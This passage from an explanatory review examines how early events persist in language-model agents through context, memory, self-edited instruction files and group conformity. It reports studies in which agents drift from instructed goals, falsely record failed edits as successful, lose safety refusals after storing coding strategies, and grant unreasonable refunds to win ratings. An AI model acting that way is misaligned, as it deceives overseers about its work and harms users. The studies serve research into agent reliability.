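*Capable but Unreliable*, which found no clear difference between successful and failed runs at the halfway point, tracked tool use instead of text. In the study, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as email, calendars and online shops. All three attempts succeeded in 12.5% of the model-task pairs and failed in 65%. The remaining 515 pairs had mixed results, so neither the model nor the task can explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

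For each task, the study lists the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same developer or family. It then scores a run by dividing the number of tools that appear in both the run and the list by the number that appear in either. A run that used four of five listed tools and one other would score 4/6, or 0.67. Successful runs scored 0.002 lower than failed ones after a tenth of the run, 0.011 higher after a quarter, 0.012 higher at the halfway point, 0.015 higher at three-quarters and 0.039 higher at the end. Only the last two gaps are statistically significant. An agent's first tool call did not predict success either, as runs that opened with the less common choice succeeded 51% of the time.

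The study concludes that runs drift gradually into failure and that no single early decision determines it. Part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the gap is nearly as large at the halfway point as at three-quarters, and the clear change comes in the last quarter. Early gaps would also be hard to detect with this measure, since a typical task takes about 20 rounds of tool calls and a tenth of the task is only two rounds. The late gap could even be a symptom of an earlier mistake that caused the failure and led the agent to try unusual tools once things stopped working. The study acknowledges that some unobserved factor could be responsible, and proposes forking runs at the three-quarter point to find out.

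The paper also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried these restarts. The estimate assumes that a restarted run would use tools as well as the successful runs did. But a fresh attempt at these tasks, which the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, succeeds only about 49% of the time, so simply trying again might produce about half the gain. An operator also would not know in advance which tasks have mixed results, and would waste restarts on those the model always fails.

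The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. The text of two runs can separate in the first 1% of a run, while measurable signs of the outcome appear only near the end. Nearly all pairs of runs differ in wording early on, including pairs that both succeed, so an early difference can't by itself distinguish success from failure. Most of these differences are probably noise, since writing "search" instead of "check" will usually lead to the same tools and the same result. The Django pair could be an exception, and a measure based on tool names might miss it because both runs began by searching the code with the same tool.

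### How long one deviation lasts

*Capable but Unreliable* also reports that after an off-path call (one to a tool outside the usual set), the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too, from a baseline of 18.1%. This resembles the reinforcement in Pólya's urn, but its long-run effect depends on how much of the past influences each new call.

Suppose that only the previous call matters, and that 18.1% is the chance of an off-path call after an on-path one. If qₜ is the chance that call t is off-path, then

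qₜ₊₁ = 0.181 + 0.227 qₜ

If two runs differ only in whether their first call was off-path, the difference between their chances of a later off-path call shrinks to 22.7% of its size with each call, because the 0.181 is the same in both. An off-path first call raises the chance that the second call is off-path by 22.7 percentage points, the third by 5.2 and the fourth by 1.2. After ten calls the effect is less than a ten-thousandth of a point. On average, each off-path call leads to about 0.3 further ones in total.

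The effect lasts much longer if the agent responds to its whole record. If the chance of an off-path call depends just as strongly on the share of all earlier calls that were off-path, the first call changes that chance by 22.7, 13.9 and 10.3 percentage points for the next three calls, and by 0.7 points a hundred calls later. In Pólya's urn, where the chance of drawing red equals the current share of red balls, the effect of the first draw never fades.

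We can't tell from the reported figure which of these is closer to the truth, because the analysis compares calls only within the same run, which removes any lasting difference between runs. But the arithmetic shows that a tendency to repeat the last step isn't enough to cause lasting divergence. Something has to store the deviation, and within a single task that can be the context or the outside world.

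### Errors that stay in the context

Models often repeat their own mistakes once those mistakes are in the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning and demonstrate it with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, so an early error didn't automatically make later updates count as wrong.

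To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of a long context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at that turn fell, even for the largest models. The researchers suggest this happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a transcript full of errors is another error.

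Models that reason at length before answering avoided self-conditioning. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer back to previous answers in their reasoning, and the software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns. For the other models, deleting old turns reduced self-conditioning, while asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

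Later work finds similar effects with other kinds of errors. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. When they were wrong, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time, and seeing earlier answers made them more confident. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models did worse when they could see their own failed program than when they started over. Seeing the failed attempt lowered scores by 6.1 points, but seeing correct solutions to other problems did not lower them, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The disadvantage disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters.

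However, clearing the context to start afresh also discards the diagnosis of what went wrong (*Feedback That Backfires*, 2026). A run can also still succeed after an agent repeats a failed step. In *Capable but Unreliable*, agents retried the tool that had just failed after about 47% of errors, in both successful and failed runs.

Repetition loops are the simplest example of a deviation stored in the context. A model writes the same phrase over and over, and each copy makes the next more likely. Farid tried to stop these loops in GPT-2, an older model, by raising the temperature when a loop began or by deleting the text back to where the loop started. These methods removed exact loops, but the resulting text was no more coherent than text generated at the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the cause of the loop is in the context, so changing the randomness of the next draw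 doesn't remove it.

### Goal drift in simulated trading

An agent's own history can also lead it away from its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the most revealing version, the agent had to maximise profit for 2 to 64 steps and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. The researchers ran each version with 20 random seeds, which varied the stocks and messages the agent saw.

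All four models drifted more after longer periods of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that counted as drift in 240 runs, but after the longest period, with messages urging it to pursue profit, it kept many stocks it should have sold. This drift would amount to path dependence only if chance events early in a run determined whether that run drifted.

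The researchers then tested where the drift was stored. Replacing the profit-seeking history with meaningless filler of the same length mostly removed the drift, so length was not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour. This test is only suggestive, because an agent that copies gibberish can't trade, and the scoring counts that as maximum drift. In a more direct test, they emptied the context but left the investments unchanged. Longer histories no longer led to more drift, so the drift was stored in the context.

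Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models barely drifted during 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps before each model took over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift. Reasoning versions resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned reliably to the original goal.

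This comparison comes close to a test of path dependence, since the same model under the same instructions behaved differently after a different history. Most models also varied considerably from run to run after the takeover, so the inherited history affected the likely outcome but did not determine it. The evidence is limited because all the takeovers continued a single drifting run, which a weaker model had produced and the researchers had selected, and the researchers followed the new agents for only ten steps. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

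Menon and colleagues also had agents maximise profit for 15 steps, then edited their instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude's reasoning version usually switched. This looks like hysteresis, because the old behaviour outlasted the instruction that had produced it. But the agents also received messages favouring profit in the second phase, so their history was not the only thing that kept them pursuing it.

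In the longest takeover test, most of the models identified the correct goal and invested new money to suit it. But they kept the unsuitable stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought, so the portfolio still deviated from the goal.

### Errors that stay in the world

If an error exists only in an agent's context, deleting it should help. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the error has also changed something outside the context. The researchers used a planning task in which an agent fills a grid, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right entry for each square. They saved 319 runs at a point where the agent had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from copies of each. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect squares ended up right.

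A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful information. In other copies, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, though the grid still held the wrong one. The share then fell to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history. The correct answer was visible in both edited versions, but nothing in the rewritten history indicated that the square still needed fixing. The note and the rewriting also differed in other ways, such as who appeared to be speaking, so it's unclear exactly why one helped and the other hurt.

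A second experiment used an agent that worked with everyday apps and had just tried to change a database. This time the researchers controlled whether the change had really happened, independently of whether the agent's record reported success. When the change hadn't happened, a false report of success cut the rate of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had happened, a true report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49%. The researchers repeated this with six more models, and in six of the eight models, the effect of the report clearly depended on the state of the database.

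Mismatches of this kind also arise when experimenters don't introduce them. In the runs that supplied the planning task's saved copies, agents declared the job finished 1,074 times. In 393 cases (37%), the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully entered.

These results show a limit to the remedy Sinha and colleagues found for self-conditioning. Deleting old turns removes mistakes the model might copy, but it can also remove the only evidence of a mistake that still needs correcting. If the shop agent ordered the wrong stock yesterday and starts today with an empty context, the order still stands, and the agent will find out only by checking the account or reading a note in its persistent memory.

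## How memory and self-edited instructions preserve early events

Persistent memory can carry an early event into later weeks, but the record of the event often changes along the way. Suppose the shop agent tries its second supplier, South, in the first week, and the delivery comes two days late because snow has closed a road. The agent logs the delay and its cause. At the end of the week, the model condenses the log into a summary with the line "South delivers late". The next Tuesday the agent needs milk, retrieves that line and orders from North. It then logs that it chose North because South is unreliable. The next summary draws on two entries against South, although South has been late only once.

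When the model writes the summary, it drops the caveat about the snow to save words, because the snow no longer seems important. When the agent logs its own decision, the new entry looks like a second piece of evidence for the error. If the agent can edit its standing instructions, it may eventually add a rule against buying fresh food from South, which it then reads before every order.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call part of this cycle error reproduction. A faulty rule shapes what an agent does, and the agent later derives a new faulty rule from the record of its actions. Deleting the first rule may not end the error, because the record remains.

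### How a mistaken note multiplies

Suppose the shop's memory holds five records about whether South can deliver fresh food on time. Four correctly indicate that it can, and one is wrong. Before each order, the scaffold retrieves one record at random, the agent follows it, and the agent then files a new record with the same advice. The first retrieval has a 20% chance of returning the wrong advice. If it does, two of the six records are then wrong, and the chance rises to 33%. It rises to 43% after a second wrong retrieval in a row, and to 50% after a third.

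This is Pólya's urn with one red ball for the wrong record and four blue balls for the correct ones. The share of wrong records settles at a random value x with density 4(1 − x)³, so wrong records have about a 6% chance of ending up in the majority. That chance rises to 19% if the agent retrieves the wrong record first and falls to 3% if it retrieves a correct one first.

If the owner notices the mistake after three uses and deletes the original record, three of the seven remaining records are still copies of it. The chance of retrieving the wrong advice therefore falls only from 50% to 43%.

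Real memory systems usually retrieve the records that best match the task instead of drawing at random. If records also score higher for having been used before, the first one the agent uses can keep ranking first indefinitely. A scaffold can counteract this by demoting records that lead to bad results. But the wrong advice about South looks like a success, because the agent orders from North and the milk arrives.

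### Logs of past cases

The simplest memory is a log of past tasks and what the agent did in each. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but if that output contained an error, the agent tends to repeat it on similar tasks.

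The researchers studied three agents. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. Most experiments used GPT-4o mini, now an old model. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases and looked up one to four of them before each task. The researchers then varied which new cases each agent stored.

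| New cases stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything gave the lowest success rate on all three jobs. To test whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases with the correct path in place of its own. The agent did better with the corrected cases from the start. The gap between corrected and uncorrected cases widened over time when the agent stored everything or when a language model did the filtering, but closed after about 2,000 tasks with the strict filter.

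Under the strict check, which relied on knowing the correct answers, deleting records that had led to poor results raised success further, from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, the same method lowered the network agent's success from 60.7% to 53.1%. An agent in an ordinary job rarely has correct answers to check against, so the weaker judge is more realistic.

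The researchers also tried deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved. This cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. In the shop, though, the same method could preserve the mistake about South, because it keeps whatever the agent already relies on.

These comparisons all start from the same memory and change the storage policy, so they show how errors persist but not that chance decides which errors an agent ends up with.

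### Summaries and rules

Summaries lose more information than logs, and the loss grows as events get older. Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, ran five simulated people in a shared apartment world for up to a year of simulated time. The scaffold kept complete logs of the latest five weeks. It replaced each older week with a summary of about 200 words, then condensed blocks of summaries into milestones of about 50 words. After 52 weeks, each character had 47 weekly summaries and about six milestones. If the milestones cover most of those weeks, each week gets about six words, which leaves little room for any single event. Luo didn't measure which details survived, and it is still unclear how often summaries drop caveats in practice.

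Unlike a summary, a rule applies lessons from past events to situations the agent hasn't met. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents should keep such rules. Their agents practised household tasks, online shopping and school science in text simulations, over ten rounds of 50 tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks.

In the most direct comparison, both versions of the agent could turn past records into guidance for the current task. One version then discarded the guidance, and the other stored it for reuse. Discarding it worked better in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, the success rate on household tasks was 54.7% when guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. On shopping, the rates were 46.3% and 34.0%. The differences were smaller with Qwen3-Coder-Next, at 96.0% and 92.7% on household tasks and 54.0% and 47.3% on shopping.

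Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of stored rules to see whether errors passed from one rule to another. They counted one rule as the parent of another if the agent had the first in its context when it produced a record that later yielded the second. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points.

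That pattern fits the proposed cycle, but hard tasks could also produce it. If an agent retrieves certain rules mainly on hard tasks, those rules will look harmful, and so will any rules it derives from the same tasks. The researchers acknowledge this. They also give no group sizes, so even the 55-point gap could come from a handful of rules. There is stronger evidence that discarding guidance helps than there is for the proposed explanation.

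### When the lesson outgrows the evidence

Self-evolving agents, which learn from their own history, can draw a lesson that was correct for their early tasks and apply it where it is wrong. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tipping Process*, using maths problems that agents could solve either by reasoning unaided or by running code.

Using the tool reduced an agent's reward by 0.5 units more than reasoning unaided did. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. An agent that can solve an easy problem without the tool should therefore skip it. On a hard problem, the tool is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers gave agents rounds of easy problems, left the results in the context, and then tested the agents on hard problems. Two of the agents had extra training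 to encourage tool use, with the standard methods DPO and GRPO.

| Model | Tool use with no history | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy with no history | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

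The extra training helped at first, but after five rounds both trained versions were less accurate than the untrained one. The figures from Han and colleagues look more like a gradual decline than the tipping point they describe, since tool use in the GRPO version fell in every round. The experimenters chose the easy problems, but in a real job an agent's first week might be easy or hard by chance.

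In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and each could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Early successes encouraged more collusion over three rounds when success required two or four colluders, but early failures discouraged it when success required six or eight.

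Path dependence could arise in this game, although this contrast isn't an example of it, because the threshold was part of the set-up. With a threshold of four, 35.7% of the GRPO-trained agents colluded initially. If eight agents chose independently at that rate, four or more would collude in about 31% of first rounds. Chance in the first round could then determine whether all eight agents later read about a success or a failure.

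Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that a memory of harmless work can weaken an agent's safety training. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed ordinary software bugs and distilled strategies from them over three rounds. When the researchers then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 54.4% of the requests with the strategies in its context, down from 99.4% before it had any memory. Its rate of successful harmful responses rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

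Adding an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%. This suggests that the model had partly been treating its old strategies as orders. Some of the remaining drop might come just from having a long block of coding advice in the context. Substituting an equally long block of unrelated text would help test this.

Shao and colleagues also tested agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance by giving them manually written memories of past actions and the ratings that followed. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good ratings, even though those actions now harmed the user or the company. In one medical case, the agent offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and breathing advice. Without the memories, none of the models behaved unsafely on these tests.

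The clearest example of a single event changing an agent comes from the same study. A customer service agent served simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten fixed requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

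This is one run with ten test requests at each point, and without a fork at round 50 we can't be sure that the refund was the cause. Even if it was, the outcome may not depend on chance for long. If unreasonable requests are common, the agent in every run will eventually receive one and reward itself for giving in. Chance would then affect only when the agent collapses, and two runs would differ only during the time when one had collapsed and the other had not.

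### Files in which an agent describes itself

Some agents can also edit a file that describes their role, values and rules, like the "soul" section in Emergence World. An early event recorded in such a file can have more influence than one recorded in an ordinary note, because the agent reads the file at every step, even when it isn't relevant to the task.

These files are also the easiest store to inspect, since an operator can compare versions line by line and restore an old one. Tallam argues that this visibility can mislead. By the time someone restores the file, the agent may have formed memories under the edited version, and those memories remain. Restoring the file achieves less the longer the operator waits.

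In Tallam's first experiment, 68% of a shift towards decisiveness survived the restoration, and the agent's answers no longer matched its own description. A second model scored the match at 3.6, compared with 7.0 for an agent whose description had never changed. However, the memories came from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent could still read about those users after the restoration. The experiment did not include an agent that met the same users but kept its original description throughout. Such an agent might have stored the same preferences and become equally decisive, which would mean the edit itself had no lasting effect.

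In a second test, in April 2026, Tallam gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten workplace security tasks and measured how far the meaning of their answers moved from those of an unedited agent. After the restoration, the distance was still about 78% of its earlier value for one model and 80% for the other. This test has a more basic problem than the first, because the memory was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance and that were unrelated to the tasks.

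Tallam cautions that the test can't distinguish a residue in memory from a general sensitivity to extra text, because no condition both restores the description and clears the memory. But the design rules out hysteresis from the edit. These models are stateless, meaning that they respond only to the text in each request. After the restoration, that text consisted of the original description and the 50 fixed items, just as it would have without the edit. The extra items may have changed the answers, and so may ordinary randomness, since Tallam compared each unedited answer only with itself.

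Because the model is stateless, the missing condition is also less informative than it sounds. As Tallam points out, restoring the description and clearing the memory would give the model the same input as the unedited agent, so its behavior would have to return to normal, apart from random variation. For operators, this means that restoring all the stored text, and anything the agent changed in the outside world, would completely remove an early event's influence.

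*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) studied what agents write when they can revise their own principles. It placed 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where characters die without water. Each character had a fixed original profile and an editable current one, which included its moral boundaries. A character could revise its current profile only after collecting enough memories it had rated as important, and it saw both profiles while revising.

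In nine runs of up to 300 steps, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The instructions asked agents to compare their old and new selves, which may have encouraged such introspective writing. A second study varied how many important memories an agent needed before revising its profile. Over three runs of 40 steps, only 8 of the 75 agents changed their profiles.

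The character Hale, a water trader, shows how early luck could matter. Hale began all nine of the longer runs with the same profile. In six, it died before it could revise anything, and in another it rewrote its profile five times. The runs also differed in how quickly the characters used up water, so luck is only part of the explanation.

Ng and colleagues planned a direct test of path dependence but did not run it. They would have compared a sudden shortage with a gradual one, and they expected the sudden shortage to make agents remove moral boundaries that they would keep under the gradual one. Even a positive result would have concerned only what the agents wrote, because the simulation doesn't enforce the boundaries and the researchers have not shown that revising them changes what an agent does.

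### Different histories, similar behaviour

Agents can also store different histories and still behave much alike. Luo's three full runs used the same characters and settings, but their summaries diverged. By week 40, one character's summaries focused on guilt about his family in the first run, on escaping into writing in the second, and on a visit he had promised in the third. Yet nobody died in any run, and no character's health fell to a warning level. At the last checkpoint, the characters' mental health scores ranged from 70 to 100, compared with 74 to 98 in a run without summaries.

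These measures are coarse, and a model assigned the scores, so the histories may have affected behaviour in ways Luo didn't record. But the runs show that different memories alone don't establish path dependence. The experiment that swapped memories between agents gives stronger evidence.

Other systems produce lasting differences because their designers built in the reinforcement. Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, describes five identical agents that develop distinct personalities. The core prototype uses no language model. Each agent moves between four states (calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic) and has a preference V for each one, starting at zero. Its chance of entering a state is proportional to a fixed base rate multiplied by e^(4V). After each step, the preference for the current state changes as follows:

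V → V + 0.05 tanh(2r)

Here r measures how well the state suits the agent's needs, which drift randomly. Before noise, r is 0.2 for a perfect fit. Each visit with a perfect fit therefore makes the state about 8% more likely relative to each of the others, and nine such visits roughly double its odds. As in Pólya's urn, states that happen to suit an agent early on become more likely later.

Over 30 repeats, the agents' tables of transition probabilities moved far apart, while those of a comparison group did not differ at all. The comparison agents recorded the same reflections as text, which Liu presents as a test of text-only memory. But the prototype never reads that text, so those agents could not have diverged. A language-model agent does read its notes, and this experiment can't show whether reading them would be enough to make agents diverge. Liu later had a language model speak for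 each agent and got distinct self-descriptions, but the model worked from numerical profiles that already differed.

Liu also tested whether these personalities could change. From step 300, the simulation penalised each agent whenever it entered its favourite state. All 150 agents across the 30 repeats switched to a different favourite, half of them within about 152 steps. Steady feedback against a habit changed it, even when it had been strongly reinforced. The shop agent would get no such feedback about South, because it no longer orders from there.

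## How groups of agents lock in an early majority

A group of agents can preserve the effect of an early event even if none of the agents remembers anything. Suppose 50 shops each have a purchasing agent. Whenever an agent reorders, it sees only a list of the suppliers the other 49 currently use. If most use a supplier called North, the agent will probably choose North too, which keeps North prominent on the list for the next agent. Clearing an agent's context wouldn't change this, because the early majority persists in the list.

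In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested groups much like this one, using nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In each main run, 50 copies of one model started with a chosen split of opinions. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other 49 agents' opinions in shuffled order and asked which of the two opinions it wanted to support. The prompt left out the agent's own previous opinion and offered no reward for agreeing.

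The researchers tracked the balance of opinion, m, defined as the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 at an even split and −1 when everyone supports B. The main example used Gemma 3 27B, with "gender self-identification" as A and "biological sex classification" as B. The researchers did 25 runs from each of seven starting splits. Groups that started evenly split consistently moved to A. When 15 agents started with A and 35 with B, some groups ended almost unanimous for A and others almost unanimous for B. When 5 started with A and 45 with B, virtually all groups ended with B.

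The runs that started at 15 against 35 are the best evidence of path dependence. The other results mostly show that the starting split matters. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The term doesn't imply that the choice is harmful, since it applies to choices between pizza and pasta as well as to political ones.

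### The conformity equation

For almost all the models and opinion pairs, the chance that an agent chose A fitted the same formula:

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The conformity β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and at β = 0 each agent is equally likely to choose A or B. The bias h is the model's own preference, positive for A and negative for B. It has the same effect as adding h to the balance the agent sees.

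The group stops drifting when the chance of choosing A equals the share of agents who already support it. This happens when

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equation has three solutions. Two are attractors, near +0.97 and −0.93, where all but one or two agents agree. The third, near −0.20, is the dividing line between them, and corresponds to 20 agents for A and 30 for B. The formula also gives the chance of each ending for a group of 50:

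| Agents for A and B | Share supporting A | Chance that the next agent chooses A | Chance that the group settles on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 35 | 30% | 23% | 10% |
| 20 and 30 | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| 25 and 25 | 50% | 60% | 92% |

Near the dividing line, one random choice can have a large effect. If the first agent to change its mind in the 20–30 group switches to A, the chance that the group settles on A rises from 52% to about 63%, and if that agent switches to B, the chance falls to about 41%. In a group split 10–40, a switch to A would raise the chance by only about half a percentage point.

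The group can leave either attractor if a run of unlikely choices carries it back across the line. With the same β and h, a group of 50 would take roughly 50,000 updates per agent, on average, to leave the state that goes against its bias. At one update an hour, that is nearly six years. A group of ten would take about 100 updates per agent, or about four days. Over a few weeks, the same tendency to conform could therefore keep a large group in that state, while only delaying a small group's return to the state its bias favors.

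### Why some choices have only one outcome

If the model's bias is strong enough, an early majority against it wears away. The second stable state exists only if β is greater than 1 and the size of the bias is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. With a bias of 0.3, a group with a majority for B tends to move towards A from any split, so all runs should end in the same place.

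When Gemma 3 27B agents chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group ended up supporting renewables, even after starting with a large majority for fossil fuels. On the gender question, Llama 3.1 8B groups had only one outcome, while Gemma groups had two. Whether a group is path dependent here depends on both the model and the question, so an operator can't infer it from either alone.

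The researchers estimated that more than 60% of the opinion pairs had two stable states for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, they took 20 random pairs per model and started ten groups on each pair with about 95% of agents opposing the model's bias. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs where this majority lasted from those where it dissolved. The S-shaped response also held at three temperatures, with five prompt wordings and in groups of 20 to 500 agents, though changing the wording could add or remove the second stable state for some pairs.

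### Tipping a group and then leaving

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which always supported B, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 ordinary ones from A to B, and the group stayed at B after they left, an effect called hysteresis. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion after the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

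In the worked example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, moving a group of 50 from A to B takes 15 stubborn agents, but moving it back takes only six, because the bias favors A. In both cases, the stubborn agents have to stay until the ordinary agents cross the dividing line. If they leave earlier, the group will probably return to its original state.

In another test, the researchers gradually replaced 30 stubborn agents favoring B with 30 favoring A, then reversed the process. The group switched at different points in the two directions, as hysteresis predicts. But the researchers allowed only 50 steps at each mix before measuring. If a step is one agent's update, each agent had on average one chance to respond, so part of the difference may be due to slow responses. The experiment in which the stubborn agents left is more convincing.

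The same thing could happen without an attacker. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so one faulty agent that posts the same recommendation under many names could make it look like the majority view long enough for the others to adopt it and maintain it.

### Song charts that start from zero

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of path dependence that is cleaner because no group started with a majority. The experiment adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose unfamiliar songs after seeing how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. It acted only once, and its recommendations raised the counts that the next agent saw.

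For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight groups of 720 agents that saw the counts in a randomly ordered list, eight groups of 720 that saw the songs ranked by count, and one group of 1,440 that saw no counts. Two random halves of the group without counts recommended the songs in nearly the same proportions. The charts of the groups that saw counts differed far more from one another. For all 13 models, when the list was ranked, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the group without counts did.

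Early choices probably caused later ones here, rather than merely predicting them. The group without counts had the same songs and the same randomness as the others, but chance differences between its agents averaged out. In the other groups, the counts made those differences persist.

In Music Lab, people partly corrected the charts over time. In 15 of 16 groups, their later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than their earlier ones did. The language models showed no consistent correction, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. This comparison is loose because people listened to real songs and could sample as many as they liked. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the differences between groups, probably because fewer good songs went unread.

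### Naming conventions and committed minorities

Agents can also lock in a choice when they meet only one other agent at a time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Both players picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own last five games but had no information that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. The winning letter varied between runs, though some letters won much more often than others.

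This preference could arise even when individual agents had none at the start. With only the letters Q and M available, a Llama 3.1 70B agent chose M in 50.8% of first games, consistent with chance. By the third game this had risen to 56.3%, because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. After the same games with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing one agent before it has any history would miss this bias.

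Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added a committed minority that always used the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The letter that tended to win from a fresh start was harder to replace. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the weaker letter even without a committed minority.

Critics have called it trivial that an agent repeats a word that has just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that this repetition doesn't explain why unbiased agents collectively favour some words, or why small minorities can overturn a word the group has settled on.

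Group size also affects how much chance matters. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), GPT-4o agents had to agree on whether to call something "Dog" or "Cat". The winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but a weak bias made "Cat" win consistently in groups of 800. An agent's random choice becomes evidence for the agent that hears it, but in a large group each choice moves the average very little. Together with the escape times above, this suggests that large groups are less likely to pick an outcome by luck, but slower to leave a bad one that somebody has pushed them into.

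### Cooperation between generations

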